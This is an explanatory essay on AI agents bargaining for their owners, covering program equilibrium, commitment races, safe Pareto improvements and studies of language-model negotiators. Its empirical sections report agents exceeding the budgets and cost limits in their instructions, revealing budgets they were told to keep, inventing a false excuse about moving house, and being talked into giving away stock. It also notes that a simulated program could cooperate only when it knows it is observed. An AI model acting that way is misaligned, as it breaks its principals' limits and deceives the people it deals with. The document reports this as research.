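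| | Part for Ruth | Part for Tom | Part for her mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (30) | 412 | 905 | 713 |
| Tom (50) | 288 | 117 | 645 |
| Her mother (20) | 761 | 334 | 925 |
| Sum without thousands | 461 | 356 | 283 |

Each of them announces only the sum of the parts they hold. The three sums add up to 1,100. Dropping the thousands leaves 100, so the upgrade is worth $100 to the household.

Additions like these take almost no work. Multiplying two secret numbers takes more, because the participants have to exchange data each time. This is still practical for votes, auctions and small bargaining problems, and in 2008 Danish farmers traded sugar-beet contracts in an auction that worked this way. It is much less practical for an AI agent that reads and judges an invention, because a language model with 70 billion parameters, the size of the mediator in the British discussions, performs roughly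 70 billion multiplications for each word or part of a word.

*Fully homomorphic encryption* lets one computer calculate on encrypted data, but every step takes far more computation than on plain data. *Zero-knowledge proofs* let an inventor prove that his invention has some property without revealing how it works. Each proof takes computation, and the buyer has to know which properties to ask about. In an example from Stephenson and colleagues, a buyer who wants a forklift receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, but the product is an elephant. They also discuss *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which could in principle hide a whole negotiation inside a program that reveals only its result. In 2025 they judged it still largely theoretical and preferred secure hardware, which is already on sale.

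None of these methods can hide what the result reveals. If Alice knows Bob's preferences and the machine announces the agreement at (25.25, 27.39), she can work out that he claimed a BATNA of exactly 24. The methods also don't ensure that the claim is true. Bob can secretly enter 24 when the bakery's offer is worth 20. A zero-knowledge proof could at least show that he holds a signed offer from the bakery for a cake of a certain size, but Alice would still have to take his word for how much he would enjoy it.

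## Separate agents for each side and how they can bind themselves

A jointly owned system can carry out an agreement itself. But when each side has its own delegate, each needs a reason to believe that the other's delegate will do its part. Suppose Ruth and Tom have each bought a small robot after all. Both robots use the kitchen, and each can clean up after itself or leave a mess. The table lists Ruth's value first, and its numbers come from the *prisoner's dilemma* in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021).

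| | Tom's robot cleans | Tom's robot leaves a mess |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's robot cleans | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ruth's robot leaves a mess | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Ruth gains 1 if her robot leaves a mess, whatever Tom's robot does. The same is true for Tom, so both robots leave a mess and each person gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both robots had cleaned. A promise from Tom's robot to clean doesn't help. If Ruth's robot believes the promise, leaving a mess gets her 4 instead of 3, and if it doesn't, 2 instead of 1. Over many evenings, each robot could respond to a mess by leaving one the next evening, but some important decisions happen only once.

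### Programs that read each other

Software can show the other side exactly how it will decide, which people can't do. In a *program game*, each principal submits a program that receives the other's source code and then chooses an action. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither principal could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. The idea also covers institutions, such as a company that reads another company's bylaws (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*).

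Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced program equilibrium in 2004, used a simple program that cleans if the other program is identical to it and otherwise leaves a mess. If Ruth and Tom both submit it, both robots clean and each owner gets 3. If Tom submits anything else, Ruth's robot leaves a mess and he gets at most 2, so he has no reason to switch. The same is true for Ruth. Two programs that always leave a mess are also in equilibrium, so letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

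Tennenholtz proved that the same method can sustain any achievable result that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold that player down to. But these equilibria are extremely fragile, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If Tom's programmer renames one variable, the two programs are no longer identical and both robots leave a mess, even though the programs would still behave in the same way towards everybody else. Ruth and Tom would therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

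### Cooperation through proof

A more robust program bases its choice on what the other program will do rather than on how its code is written. Barász and colleagues proposed one in 2014 that tries to prove, from the other program's code, that the other will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

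When two such programs meet, Ruth's robot cleans only if it can prove that Tom's will, and Tom's cleans only if it can prove that Ruth's will. Although these conditions are circular, both robots clean. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Suppose there were a proof that both robots clean. Both programs would find it and clean, so the statement would be true. The proof system can reproduce this argument, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both robots clean. Both programs then find that proof and clean.

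This form of the theorem sets no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch proved a bounded version, in which the programs still cooperate if both check every proof up to a large enough length.

Such programs are hard to predict, even for specialists. In 2022, Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems and called even the outcomes of single games counterintuitive and poorly understood. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled an open question about how the program described here fares against one that cooperates unless it can prove that the other defects. They verified their results with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Some outcomes still depend on an unanswered question about how long certain proofs must be.

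### Cooperation through simulation

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld suggested a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies whatever that program does.

If both robots use it, Ruth's usually simulates Tom's, which usually simulates Ruth's, and so on. With ε at 5%, a chain has 19 simulations on average. Eventually one simulated program cooperates without simulating anything, and each program above it copies that, up to the real robots. Both robots then clean, and each owner gets 3.

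To see whether Tom could do better, suppose that he submits a program that cleans with probability *q* when it faces Ruth's. Her robot then cleans with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. In the table above, Tom starts from 1, gains 1 if his own robot leaves a mess and gains 2 if Ruth's cleans, so he expects

$$1+(1-q)+2\big(\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)q\big)=2+2\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)q$$

As long as ε is below one half, this grows with *q*, so his best choice is to clean every time. With ε at 5%, a robot that never cleans earns him 2.1 instead of 3. Ruth risks the 0.1 so that the simulations eventually stop.

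This program can also cooperate with others its author never saw. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that this program and the proof-based program cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium. Ruth and Tom can therefore choose different methods, which Tennenholtz's test for identical code does not allow.

With three parties, the method stops working. A program that simulates both of the others starts almost two new simulations for each one it runs, so the number grows exponentially. It could simulate only one of them, chosen at random, but then it may not learn whom to punish. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the second and third players can each give everyone 3 or keep 8, and the first player can only move 3 from one of them to the other. If everybody cooperates, each gets 6. If the second player keeps the 8, it gets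 11. The first player's penalty reduces this to 8, which is still more than 6, so deterring the second player requires the third to stop contributing too, which reduces the payoff to 5. But if the first player simulates only the second and sees it defect, it can't tell whether the second was punishing the third or should be punished itself.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list determines how many rounds of simulation there will be, and each simulated program receives a shortened list, so all the simulations stop together. The programs can then simulate everyone and identify who defected first. This lets them sustain any achievable result that gives every player strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Simulation-based programs that lack a shared list cannot sustain every result that Tennenholtz's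 programs can.

### The rush to commit first

An agent that can bind itself to cooperate can also bind itself to a threat. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives a version in which both drivers get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver has just done the same, in which case they crash. Clifton uses Daniel Kokotajlo's term *commitment race* for the resulting rush to commit first.

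Suppose Ruth's delegate thinks there is a probability *p* that Tom's has already committed without anyone noticing, and suppose Tom's will swerve if it hasn't committed. Ruth's expected payoff is −10*p* + (1 − *p*) if her delegate also commits, and −*p* if it swerves. Committing is therefore better whenever *p* is below 10%. If each side commits with a probability of 10%, neither can do better by changing its behaviour, and they crash one time in a hundred.

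The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes a similar case. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they find out. They could add a clause that withdraws the demand if the other side has made an incompatible one, but this gives the other side a reason to demand more, so each may prefer to leave the clause out.

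Transparency can help prevent dangerous commitments, but it can also encourage them. A country that watches its rival closely may notice a doomsday device while the rival is still building it. But a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw away her steering wheel if the other driver can see her do it. Clifton leaves open which effect is larger, and it probably depends on timing. Inspection seems safest when it reveals an agent's commitment before it takes effect.

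Letting programs read each other's code doesn't prevent such failures either. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and no meeting is worth 0 to each. Each principal expects the other's program to give way to one that always insists on its own principal's preferred slot. Both therefore submit programs that insist regardless of the other's code, and no meeting takes place.

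### Different ideas of a fair deal

Even without threats, delegates can fail to agree because there are several reasonable rules for dividing the gains. Stastny and colleagues examined this kind of failure in 2021. Alice and Bob's bargaining over the cake, with BATNAs of 10 and 24, shows how it happens.

Suppose Alice's delegate accepts only what Nash's product rule gives her, and Bob's accepts only what the egalitarian rule gives him. No agreement satisfies both, so Alice falls back on her leftovers and Bob on the bakery's offer.

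| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow Alice's rule | 25.25 | 27.39 |
| Both follow Bob's rule | 15.16 | 29.16 |
| Each insists on its own rule | 10 | 24 |

Alice loses 5.16 by insisting on her own rule instead of accepting Bob's, and Bob loses 3.39 by insisting on his instead of accepting hers. Each delegate follows a defensible principle and would have reached a deal with a copy of itself, so testing a delegate only against copies of itself won't reveal the problem.

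A more flexible delegate would accept either rule. If both delegates were flexible, they could toss a coin to choose the rule, which is worth about 20.2 to Alice and 28.3 to Bob. But if Bob knows that Alice's delegate will accept any rule with a respectable argument behind it, he has good reason to send a delegate that insists on the egalitarian one. Flexibility makes agreement more likely but also makes a delegate easier to exploit. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing on a rule before they know the details of the case, because neither could yet tell which rule favoured it.

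### Making disagreement less costly

*Safe Pareto improvements* let the delegates bargain as they would have done anyway, but change what happens when the bargaining fails. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country delegates the decision to a commission, which chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country with an army can invade one without, which is worth 5 to the invader and −5 to the victim. Each commission will therefore raise an army whatever the other does, and if both also demand the desert, the countries go to war.

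Suppose both parliaments now forbid their commissions to raise an army and tell them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war.

| What the commissions do | Value with armies | Value the commissions are told to assume | Real value without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| One demands, the other gives way | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both give way | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

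The commissions now face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. Whenever one of them would have given way, the result is as good as before. Whenever they would have gone to war, two leaders go to the desert without soldiers instead, and each country gets 1 rather than −3. Neither parliament has to predict its commission's behavior or specify a fair division.

If the commissions play the game's symmetric equilibrium, for example, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so there is a war one time in sixteen and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. The new instructions raise it to 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer designed their method to work without predicting how the delegates will play. It instead makes two assumptions about them. The first is that they never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the other side does, and that removing such options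 does not change how they choose among the rest. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

Each parliament must make its new instructions conditional on the other's, or the other country could raise an army and take everything. The method therefore still needs programs, or something like them, that can verify each other's instructions.

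The second assumption is easy to doubt. Suppose Aliceland's commission realizes that a clash no longer does any harm and demands the desert every time, while Bobbesia's commission follows its instructions to treat a clash as war, and so gives way. Bobbesia then gets 0, less than the 0.75 it could expect before. A safe Pareto improvement is safe only if the delegates act on the values they are given, and if nobody chooses a more aggressive delegate because a clash has become less harmful.

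Agents can also make conflict less harmful without changing their demands. Two countries that trust the same war simulator can simulate the war and divide the territory according to the result. If the territory is worth 100 and one side has a 60% chance of winning, they expect 60 and 40 from the simulation. If a real war would do 20 worth of damage to each side, they expect only 40 and 20 from fighting. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat as a historical precedent. It also describes *surrogate goals*, which deflect threats. Ruth could design her delegate to care slightly more about a worthless vase than about her bicycle, and to make the same concessions to threats against either. A blackmailer would then do better to threaten the vase, and if he carries out the threat, she loses nothing that matters to her.

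### Results from 2024 to 2026

The original theory covers principals who cannot say how likely any outcome is. DiGiovanni and colleagues asked whether principals who do have such beliefs, and maximise their expected utility, would also choose these improvements. Their programs can *renegotiate*. Each contains a default program and a list of outcomes it would accept if the defaults clash. If the lists overlap, the programs choose a best outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, they keep the outcome that the defaults produced.

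In the meeting example, one assistant insists on slot 1 but will also accept any outcome that is no better than slot 1 for either side. The other does the same with slot 2. The best outcome that both assistants accept is meeting in slot 3, which gives each principal 1. Neither assistant's fallback gives the other a reason to be stubborn, because a stubborn opponent gets no more from it than from giving in.

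DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions, principals are always willing to use programs that guarantee each of them at least the worst payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. The value of this guarantee depends on the game. In the meeting example, it raises each person's minimum payoff from 0 to 1. In the cake example, it adds nothing, because the efficient outcomes include those where Alice or Bob gets no cake. The guarantee protects against results worse than complete surrender, such as a devastating war, but offers much less protection against an ordinary failure to make a deal.

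The most questionable assumption is that nobody expects to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. A delegate might well bargain harder against any opponent known to have a fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this objection among the open questions. It adds that one of the published programs needs reworking because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation. The proofs also assume that both sides commit at the same time and can check how the other program would have responded to a different opponent.

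Other work looks for commitments that are easier to make. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that the parties can verify only afterwards. It also assumes that delegates play equivalent games in the same way. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) have the delegates play a *token game*, in which they only write their choices on paper. The principals agree beforehand what each pair of choices will lead to.

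In one of their examples, the players face a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede everything. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never do this voluntarily, because swerving is always better. In the token game it becomes useful, because the first player can pay part of the 8 back. If the delegates write down "dare" and "swerve", which would ordinarily be worth 5 and 1, the second player concedes and the first pays back 3, so they end up with 5 and 3. All the other results improve too:

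| What the delegates write down | Ordinary result | Result of the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new value is half the old one plus 2.5. This only changes the scale, so the delegates have no reason to choose differently.

If there is no option to concede, the two players can sell a bet to an outsider. In ordinary Chicken with these numbers, every result is worth 6 in total except a crash, which is worth −18. The players agree never to actually crash. If both delegates write down "dare", the players choose a harmless result instead and pay the difference of 24 to the buyer, so that each is as badly off as after a crash. If each delegate dares one time in six, this happens one time in 36, and the bet is worth 2/3. The players split the price,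 which is a pure gain because they would otherwise have lost the 24 in the crash. The scheme works only if the buyer cannot influence the delegates and the players have made no other commitments before the sale. Otherwise they could raise the price by making a crash more likely.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested how often these methods apply, using 50,000 random games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 options. Safe improvements were much more common and larger with payments than with earlier methods. Random payoffs may not resemble real disputes, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the frequencies. Payments also made it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because the same gain can be divided in many ways. The players therefore face a milder form of the original bargaining problem, in which they lose only the improvement if they fail to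 agree.

### Inspecting a real system

The programs in these theorems are a few lines long. A delegate built on a large neural network has billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to prove much about what such a network will do. Cooper and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer simulation, which works even on programs that nobody understands. But Ruth's robot needs a complete copy of Tom's to simulate it, and a company or a state would be unlikely to give a rival a copy of its best system. The simulated program must also be unable to tell that it is in a simulation, or it could clean there and leave a mess in the real kitchen.

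Partial information about the other program may be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues give each program a belief about which program it faces, instead of access to the other's code. The belief can be based, for example, on test questions or on knowing that both agents come from the same family of models. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in a simulated process in which successful programs spread.

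The more there is to gain by cheating, the more accurate an inspection has to be. Suppose Ruth's robot inspects Tom's, correctly predicts with probability *r* whether it will clean, and cleans only if it predicts that Tom's robot will. With the payoffs in the first table, Tom's expected payoff is 1 + 2*r* if his robot cleans and 4 − 2*r* if it doesn't, so cleaning is better for him only if *r* is above 75%. If leaving a mess gained him 1.8 instead of 1, the inspection would have to be right more than 95% of the time.

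Even a perfect inspection covers only the program that Tom shows, and he can show a cooperative program but run another. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that exact reading of code is an idealisation and leave relaxing it to future work. Secure hardware of the kind that Stephenson and colleagues proposed for selling inventions is a partial answer, because its chips can sign a statement of which program they have loaded. But that statement may not cover everything that affects a delegate's behaviour. For example, the operator of a language model can change its instructions or block some of its messages before they arrive.

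Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, help here because everyone can see the code that runs. They can bind money or other assets that the blockchain controls, but they cannot make a robot clean a kitchen. Laws can bind more widely. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that countries in climate negotiations could pass bills that take effect only if other countries' bills contain certain terms. However, binding a delegate helps only as far as the delegate controls what the principal can do. A parliament can repeal a bill, and Tom can leave a mess himself after his robot has cleaned.

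### Agents that others can copy

The last of Critch's six open problems concerns machines that others can copy or simulate. Standard decision theory assumes that what the world contains is independent of what the agent decides, which is false when the world contains copies of the agent. If Ruth and Tom buy identical robots that receive identical information, either both robots will clean and each owner will get 3, or both will leave a mess and each owner will get 2. A robot that takes the other's action as fixed will calculate that its owner gains 1 by leaving a mess, so both owners will end up with 2.

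Program games avoid some of this difficulty because the principals choose the programs and standard game theory describes that choice well. The difficulty returns when delegates make decisions that nobody programmed in advance.

Critch was particularly worried about extortion. Suppose a criminal has copied Ruth's robot and can test threats on the copy. He finds that the copy will pay $100 to prevent $1,000 of damage, so he makes the same threat to Ruth. Paying is then cheaper than refusing, but he made the threat only because the copy paid. If the copy had refused every time, and carrying out threats would leave him worse off, he would have had no reason to threaten Ruth.

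This undermines the method that Critch used for his own theorem. The method computes a policy backwards from the last step, which works when the best action after one series of events does not depend on what the policy would do after another. Here it does depend on that, because what the robot would do if threatened determines whether anyone threatens it. In 2017 Critch knew of no comparable method for this setting. A simple rule never to pay isn't an obvious solution, because a criminal may carry out his threats anyway, and the rule can become another harsh commitment if the robot treats every hard bargain as a threat.

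### Building one successor together

Alternatively, both sides can give up their separate delegates and build a jointly owned system. Neither side then has to predict what the other's machine will do, and the two sides can't end up running incompatible bargaining rules. They also have only one program to inspect, and they can inspect it while they build it.

But they have to trust the shared system more than they would trust a delegate. Ruth can switch off a delegate that serves her badly and still have her own robot. If she shares a system with Tom and it contains an error, or he has secretly altered it, she has nothing else to protect her interests. A shared system makes an agreement easier to keep, but it is harder to replace than separate delegates. It looks more attractive when the main danger is that one side will cheat or that two machines will clash, and less attractive when nobody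 is sure how to build a system that does what its owners want.

The parties still have to bargain over what their shared system will do. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AI agents negotiate over the values of a common successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation, both keep their demands, but if these clash, they fight for control without the device. That result is still very bad, but it is survivable. Delegates that can renegotiate may therefore be most useful at this stage.

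## What tests of negotiating agents have found

Programs bargained with each other and with people long before language models did. In the 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a tournament of programs that repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, and since 2010 the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition has matched programs that exchange formal offers. *Human-computer Coalition Formation in Weighted Voting Games* (Mash, Fairstein and colleagues, 2020) tested software against people. Five players, each with a certain number of votes, bargained over 100 points. A randomly chosen player proposed a coalition with at least 10 votes and a division of the points among its members, who all had to accept. The software estimated from earlier games how likely people were to accept a given share, and made the proposal with the highest expected payoff for itself. In 594 games, two of its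 three versions earned more as proposers than people did. People often included more partners than they needed, or offered shares that did not match their partners' bargaining power.

A language model can bargain in ordinary language, so a principal only has to tell it what she wants. Four studies tested how well this works: *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) and Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026).

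| Study | Task | Models | Size | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Agents with instructions from 253 people bargain over a chair, a lease and a job | GPT-4o-mini on both sides | About 120,000 negotiations | Value created, value claimed, the other side's satisfaction |
| Zhu and colleagues | A buyer and a seller haggle over electronics, vehicles and homes | Nine, from GPT-3.5 to o3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 20,250 negotiations | Price, profit, breaches of limits |
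| Bansal and colleagues | Customers' agents find and pay restaurants or building contractors | Several, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, five runs each | Customers' total gain |
| Anthropic | Agents buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees | Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | 782 deals in four markets | Prices, number of deals, satisfaction |

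The figure of 20,250 is the product of nine buyers, nine sellers, 50 products and five budgets. Of the four studies, only Anthropic's involved real goods. A model interviewed each employee for under ten minutes, and each agent then had $100 to spend. The agents traded in four parallel markets without consulting anyone. Afterwards, the employees handed over the goods sold in one of these markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

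### Efficient deals

In the simulated marketplace, a customer gains only if a business offers everything she asked for. The researchers set the value of a complete order at twice its average price. Suppose Ruth wants a meal that costs $10 on average, at a restaurant with parking. A suitable meal is worth $20 to her, so she gains $11 if she buys it for $9. If she pays $8 for a meal at a restaurant without parking, she loses $8. Her agent therefore has to ask the right questions as well as find a low price.

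GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain when the system gave each agent the three best-matching businesses. When the agents had to search for themselves, the leading commercial models did less well, but still better than buying the cheapest matching meal without asking about parking.

Customers did worse when their agents had more businesses to choose from. In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 lowered customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may be capable of better results. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many were listed. Gemini contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the models interact badly with the market's design, because a long list contains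 more poor matches, which fill the agent's memory with irrelevant conversations and send it more bad offers. A better search tool could therefore help even if the model stayed the same.

In a simple sale, the price only moves money from one side to the other, and value is lost when two parties who could both gain fail to agree. The sellers in the study by Zhu and colleagues differed in how they balanced profit per sale against the number of sales. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but closed few deals, while GPT-3.5 closed many at thin margins. GPT-4.1 did fairly well on both and earned 13.3 times as much in total as GPT-3.5. A high rate of agreement is not always a good sign, because the lowest of the five budgets was 20% below the seller's cost. In that fifth of the negotiations, no price could suit both sides and the agents should have walked away. Instead, some buyers using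 weaker models on low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, kept asking for a discount after the seller had named a final price, until the limit of 30 rounds ended the conversation. This is mainly a weakness of the model, though a shorter limit would waste fewer rounds.

Completed deals and profits don't show how good an agent is, because a seller can profit at the buyer's expense without any overall gain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) therefore compares agents in a supply chain with what game theory predicts for perfectly rational bargainers who have private information. This comparison can distinguish agents that create value from those that take it from the other side and those that destroy it, either by delaying or by accepting a contract that leaves their own principal worse off.

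Even agents that bargain well can allocate goods badly if they know too little about their principals. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each gave away a book, and agents that had chatted with them for five minutes traded the books. Each person and their agent also ranked the same ten books, and the two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information. A longer interview might fix that problem, which better negotiating would not. In the earlier experiment, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

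### Staying within a limit

Zhu and colleagues gave each buyer a budget and told each seller what the product had cost. They instructed both to reject any deal beyond these limits. The table shows how often some of the models broke the limits.

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
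| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The two weakest negotiators went over budget most often, but among the other models, better negotiators were not more likely to stay within budget. The best negotiator overall, o3, overspent more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Every model stayed within budget when the budget covered the retail price, so overspending affected only buyers with less money. Even an agent that overspends on only 2% of purchases has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 50 purchases, if the breaches are independent.

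The models' errors could affect the outcome because the limits were written only in the agents' instructions, and another language model decided from the conversation whether there was a deal. Ordinary software can refuse any payment above a fixed amount, whatever the agent has agreed to. Bansal and colleagues mention a Google payment protocol that already requires cryptographically signed "mandates" for purchases by agents. With such a check, it would matter much less how often newer models still break their limits.

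A cap doesn't stop an agent from overpaying below it. When the budget was 20% above the retail price, several models sometimes paid more than the retail price. Typically the seller asked how much the buyer could spend, the buyer answered despite instructions not to reveal its budget unless necessary, and the seller raised its price to match. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not overpay in this way, so better models seem to have largely overcome the problem. Tom can still protect himself if he uses an older model. If he is willing to spend $120 on a lamp with a list price of $100, he can tell his agent that the budget is $100, so that it can't reveal the higher figure.

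Buyers with generous budgets also bargained less hard. The average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budgets where buyers did best and worst. Part of that gap comes from the experiment's design, since a buyer who can afford only the wholesale price must get a large discount or buy nothing. But Zhu and colleagues also saw buyers with large budgets accept the first price within their budget, although their instructions were to get the lowest price.

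People can push an agent further than another agent usually does. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* got an AI agent to give away its entire stock, including a games console and a live fish. The model was too easy to persuade, and somebody had also given it the authority to give goods away.

Some breaches do not involve exceeding a numerical limit, so a spending cap would not prevent them. One agent in Anthropic's market, while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with an employee's dog, apologised for a late reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Nobody had told it to write this. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. This false excuse was harmless, but a false claim about a product could make the agent's principal liable.

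Principals can instead keep the final decision, as Bansal and colleagues recommend for high-stakes transactions. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of 243 people in three-person bargaining games, distinguishes an advisor that volunteers recommendations, a coach that comments on what the person has in mind, and a delegate that acts alone. The first two keep the person involved in every offer, which takes time that many people hope to save by using an agent.

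### When one side has the better model

To test the effect of unequal agents, Anthropic randomly assigned each employee in two of its four markets either Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5, with even odds. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Opus sold 44 items in one market that Haiku sold in the other, and got an average of $3.64 more per item. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. In a wider comparison that allowed for differences between the items, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12.

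The models were assigned at random, so this is good evidence that the model caused the difference. The evidence has two limits. The price comparisons cover only completed sales, so Opus may have done well partly by finding more eager buyers. And the employees exchanged goods only from a market where everyone had Opus, so the deals in the unequal markets were never carried out, although nobody knew this until after the survey.

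Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated sales. They compared mismatched pairs with a pair in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, using 39 negotiations that every pair had completed. Weaker buyers paid between 1% and about 2% more, and weaker sellers received between 7% and 14% less. The average price was about $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect home sales. A weak seller probably loses more than a weak buyer because the list price limits how much a buyer can lose. Two strong agents settled on average only about 6% below the list price, so even a buyer who never asked for a discount would have paid little more, whereas a seller could have accepted a much lower price.

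Employees gave almost the same fairness ratings to deals made by Opus and Haiku. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Employees with Opus were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference could easily be chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one unequal market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

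Anthropic infers that people who get worse deals might not realise it. That is plausible, since a seller who gets $38 for a broken bicycle doesn't know she could have got $65. But the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on prices. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, so the test could have missed a moderate preference. An average rating near 4 can also result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. Employees who volunteered to trade ping-pong balls with their colleagues may also care less about a few dollars than people who sell things for a living.

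This inequality will persist as long as some people have better models than others, even if all models improve. A marketplace could remove it by supplying everyone with the same model, as Anthropic did in two of its markets. But a company that pays for a stronger negotiator would have little reason to join.

### First offers, friendly words and planted instructions

The strongest bias in the simulated marketplace was toward the first proposal an agent received. Agents chose it between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third, so a restaurant would gain more of these customers by answering faster than by improving its food. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors, but even then it chose the first proposal 4.5 times as often as the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time.

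These agents had instructions to find the lowest suitable price, so taking the first good offer was a mistake, although it can be sensible when delay is harmful. Every model tested had this bias, even those released in 2025. The rules of the market probably make it worse, because proposals arrive one at a time and the agent can pay immediately. When the researchers changed only the order of three identical businesses in a list of search results, the leading models chose each position about equally often. A marketplace that showed all proposals together after a deadline might therefore avoid much of the problem.

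Tone affects negotiations even when no person takes part in the conversation. Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate the warmth and dominance that each of 253 participants had written into an agent's instructions. Warm agents thanked the other side more often and reached agreement more often. In the negotiations over a lease and a job, where the sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues, warm agents also earned more points overall. But when they reached a deal, they earned less from it than colder agents did. Dominant agents earned more from the deals they made but somewhat reduced the joint value.

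A warm agent can earn fewer points per deal and still score higher overall by closing more deals. In a hypothetical case where failing to reach a deal scores zero, a warm agent that closes 80% of its negotiations for 50 points each averages 40 points, while a less warm one that closes 60% for 60 points each averages 36. Whether warmth helps therefore depends on how bad it is to leave without a deal. These results are also correlations. People who wrote friendly instructions may have written better ones in other ways, and all the agents ran on one small model, which may respond to courtesy more than a stronger one would.

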